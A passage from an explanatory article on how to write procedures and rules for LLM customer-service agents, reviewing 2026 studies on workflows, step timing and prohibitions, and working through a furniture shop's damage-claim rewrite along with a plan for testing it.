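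Layout alone seems to have little effect on capable models. With the full codebooks, Çelebi and Penczynski found almost no significant differences between headings, bullet lists and plain prose. They did not test ranked rules or exceptions, where a table might be more useful.

Workflows have had mixed results. The workflow version of the telecoms policy in *τ²-Bench* helped slightly under normal conditions, but it also contained more specific detail than the original, so the gain may not come from the workflow format. A later paper, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), separates the effect of the workflow from the effect of who keeps track of it. It turned each policy into a graph of steps and tested it with GPT 5.4. In the tracked versions, a second copy of the model checked the agent's progress after each customer message and gave it instructions for what to do next. The table shows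 how many tasks the agent completed in all four attempts.

| Tasks | Policy alone | Workflow in the agent's prompt | Policy, progress tracked | Workflow, progress tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 23 | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Shop (40) | 23 | 14 | 23 | 29 |
| Telecoms (40) | 10 | 13 | 14 | 27 |

Putting the workflow in the agent's own prompt barely helped in two fields and seemed to hurt in the shop, where the agent completed nine fewer tasks. That drop is about two standard errors if the runs are independent samples, so it is suggestive but not firm. The workflow helped much more when the agent didn't have to keep track of its own place in it. The second model adds about $0.40 per conversation.

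### When to show a rule

An agent can also receive one step of a procedure at a time. *Beyond IVR* uses a test called JourneyBench to compare this with putting the whole procedure in one prompt. A conversation scores zero if the agent omits, adds or misorders a tool call. Otherwise, the score depends on the details the agent supplies to the tools.

| GPT-4o's situation | Whole procedure | Current step only |
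|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks some information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

Showing only the current step made no difference when everything worked. It helped when something went wrong, because agents with the whole procedure often carried on after a failure or when information was missing. But the step-by-step version also removed the tools for other steps, so some of the gain may come from making the wrong action impossible. The four models tested are old, and newer ones may recover better from these problems.

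An agent can't apply some rules until it has found a particular fact. For example, it must know what kind of customer it is dealing with before it can apply a rule for large business customers. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, built a memory system that shows the agent such a rule when that fact appears. They tested it on 71 scenarios in which an agent receives corrections while working on one company and then has to apply them to another.

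Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 10 per cent of the requirements without memory, 55 per cent with excerpts retrieved from earlier conversations and 95 per cent with the full system. The full system turns descriptions of past corrections into short directives. For example, it turns a user's casual remark about putting the currency next to an amount into an explicit rule. The system added an average of 159 tokens of guidance per query, compared with 1,705 for the excerpts.

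The system shows formatting rules from the start because a search based on a question about a company's revenue is unlikely to find a rule about currency symbols. For an office handbook, this suggests keeping universal requirements always visible and showing conditional ones when the events that trigger them occur.

The 40-point gain is evidence for the combination more than for any single part. Vahdat and Vaezipoor introduced the directives, the triggers and a method for resolving conflicts at the same stage, so the separate effect of timing is unknown. They also wrote the test and its scoring criteria.

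### Prohibitions, instructions and reasons

Forbidding something can fail when it is what the model would normally do. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with one-word answers and banned the expected word, as in asking for the capital of France without "Paris". For each prompt, Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would use the word if nobody banned it. With the ban in place, the chance of a violation roughly followed

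1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀)).

The model used the banned word in 5 per cent of answers when P₀, its probability of using the word without a ban, was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when P₀ was at least 0.8. In the second group, the ban still reduced use from at least 80 per cent to 44 per cent, although Rana describes this pattern as bans backfiring. The ban backfired, in the sense of making the word more likely, in 27 per cent of the prompts that failed and 13 per cent of those that succeeded.

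Habit has a similar effect in programming. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports compliance above 99 per cent for rules that match a model's usual way of writing code, and a 9.3-point gap for rules that go against it. Changing how compactly the rules were written did not close the gap. Models also seemed to find instructions to use something easier to follow than instructions to avoid something.

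*Guardrails Beat Guidance*, the earlier coding study, favoured prohibitions, but its only significant result concerned a ban on unrelated refactoring, which a model can obey by doing less. A ban on the obvious answer is harder to obey if the model isn't given an alternative. The same may be true of the unauthorised dismissal in the handbook test, where the agent had an urgent order and needed to know what to do instead.

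*AgentGuard* (2026) offers a useful template for such rules, with five fields: when the rule applies, what not to do, any exception, what to do instead, and at which stage to check. The exception matters as much as the alternative, because without an exception a ban can block legitimate work.

Giving reasons for a rule may not improve compliance. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each directive, scores stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tried. They think a reason makes the model more likely to judge whether the rule should apply. That could help in cases the rule's author did not foresee, but a test that mainly rewards compliance would not show it.

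### What the developers advise

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend shorter prompts for their newer models. The coding results behind this advice, described earlier, do not show the effect of decision rules alone.

In Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation. It favours firm rules where errors would be severe, where a model's judgement may be unreliable or where flexibility would invite manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, ranks instructions by authority. It includes rules that nobody can override and defaults that developers or users can change.

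These are design principles for general-purpose models, not measurements of how well agents follow an organisation's handbook. They do suggest an easy improvement, which is to mark each rule as binding or a default. For example, a handbook could mark the need for a manager's approval of a dismissal as binding and the usual length of an exit interview as a default. Without these labels, the agent has to guess which rules an urgent email can override.

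### A worked rewrite

Suppose an experienced manager at a furniture shop writes this procedure for damage claims:

> Deal with claims promptly and use common sense. They should arrive within 14 days. Replace the item if the damage is serious and offer a partial refund if it is minor. Don't pay for wear and tear. Large refunds need approval.

The manager knows what "serious", "minor" and "large" mean, but the agent does not. The text also leaves open what happens when serious damage results from wear. To fill these gaps, a colleague asks the manager about pairs of cases that differ in one fact. The manager makes different offers for a scratch on top of a table and the same scratch underneath. A loose chair leg always leads to a replacement, even if wear loosened it, because someone could fall. The manager also always asks for a photograph but had not thought to mention it.

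Ordinary code can check the deadline, the size of the refund and the approval. The model has to judge only the damage. Once the agent has opened the claim and any photographs, the scaffold shows it this table, with an instruction to choose the first row that fits:

| Row | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No photograph shows the reported damage | Ask for a photograph |
| 2 | A part that carries weight, glass or electricity is cracked, loose or missing, whatever the cause | Replace the item |
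| 3 | The marks come from gradual use, such as a rubbed armrest | Decline the claim |
| 4 | The damage is visible when the item stands in its normal position | Offer a replacement or a partial refund |
| 5 | Any other damage | Offer a partial refund |

Two worked examples follow the table. A scratch on the underside of a table belongs in row 5, and a loose chair leg belongs in row 2 even though the joint is worn. If the agent cannot tell from the photographs which row fits, it passes the claim to a person.

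One more rule covers customers who report a promise from another employee. It uses the five fields from *AgentGuard*:

- When: a customer says that an employee has already promised a refund.
- Do not: treat the customer's statement as proof of the promise.
- Unless: the claim record contains the promise.
- Instead: note the statement and pass the claim to the manager.
- Apply: before making any offer.

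The rewrite drops "promptly" and "use common sense" because neither changes a decision. It keeps the manager's unwritten conventions, which are most likely to help a capable model. The evidence for its other features, especially the table, is weaker, so the shop should test the rewrite before relying on it.

### A test with and without the procedure

The shop could test the rewrite on past claims that played no part in the interviews, comparing four prompts:

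1. The list of possible results, with no procedure.
2. The list and the manager's original paragraph.
3. The list and the rewrite.
4. The list and neutral text as long as the rewrite.

Every prompt needs the list, because otherwise an agent without the procedure could fail by not knowing which answers the shop accepts. The neutral text shows whether any change comes from the rules or just from a longer prompt. The shop should settle the whole design before the first run, as in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents' rule files. The model, tools and coded checks should be the same throughout, and all four prompts should appear at the same point in the task. A separate comparison can then test the effect of when the prompt appears.

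Two experienced employees should decide each claim independently, using only the evidence available to the agent. The manager settles their disagreements, and the shop separately reports any claims that remain arguable. A third employee then audits every claim where the agent's answer differed from the answer key under any prompt, plus a random sample of claims where it matched the key under every prompt. The auditor should not know which answer came from the key. The random sample can catch errors that the agent and the key share, which the customs audit could not do.

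The shop needs to run each prompt several times because the same prompt does not always produce the same answer. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8 to 12 per cent of classifications changed when researchers ran the same prompt 30 to 50 times. The shop should average the runs for each claim, then compare the prompts claim by claim. Treating five runs of one claim as five separate claims would make the result look more certain than it is.

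For example, suppose the agent gets each claim right about 70 per cent of the time, and the true effect of the rewrite varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points. With k runs per prompt, the variance of the measured difference for one claim is about

0.2² + (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) / k.

This is 0.46 for one run and 0.124 for five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gain of five points, the shop would need about 1,440 claims with one run each, or about 390 with five runs each. Five runs use more computing per claim, but employees would have over a thousand fewer claims to decide and audit.

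The shop should count wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately, and take the results from the claim records instead of the agent's final report. It should also record runs that reach a time or spending limit. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash hit its spending limit in 23 of 31 attempts when given specific procedures and in 14 of 31 when given the rules alone. It solved one fewer task with the procedures, but the limit may have hidden some of their benefit.

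If the rewritten procedure does better, the shop still won't know which part helped. To find out, it can remove the examples, the order of the rows or the rule about promises, one at a time, and repeat the test on new claims.
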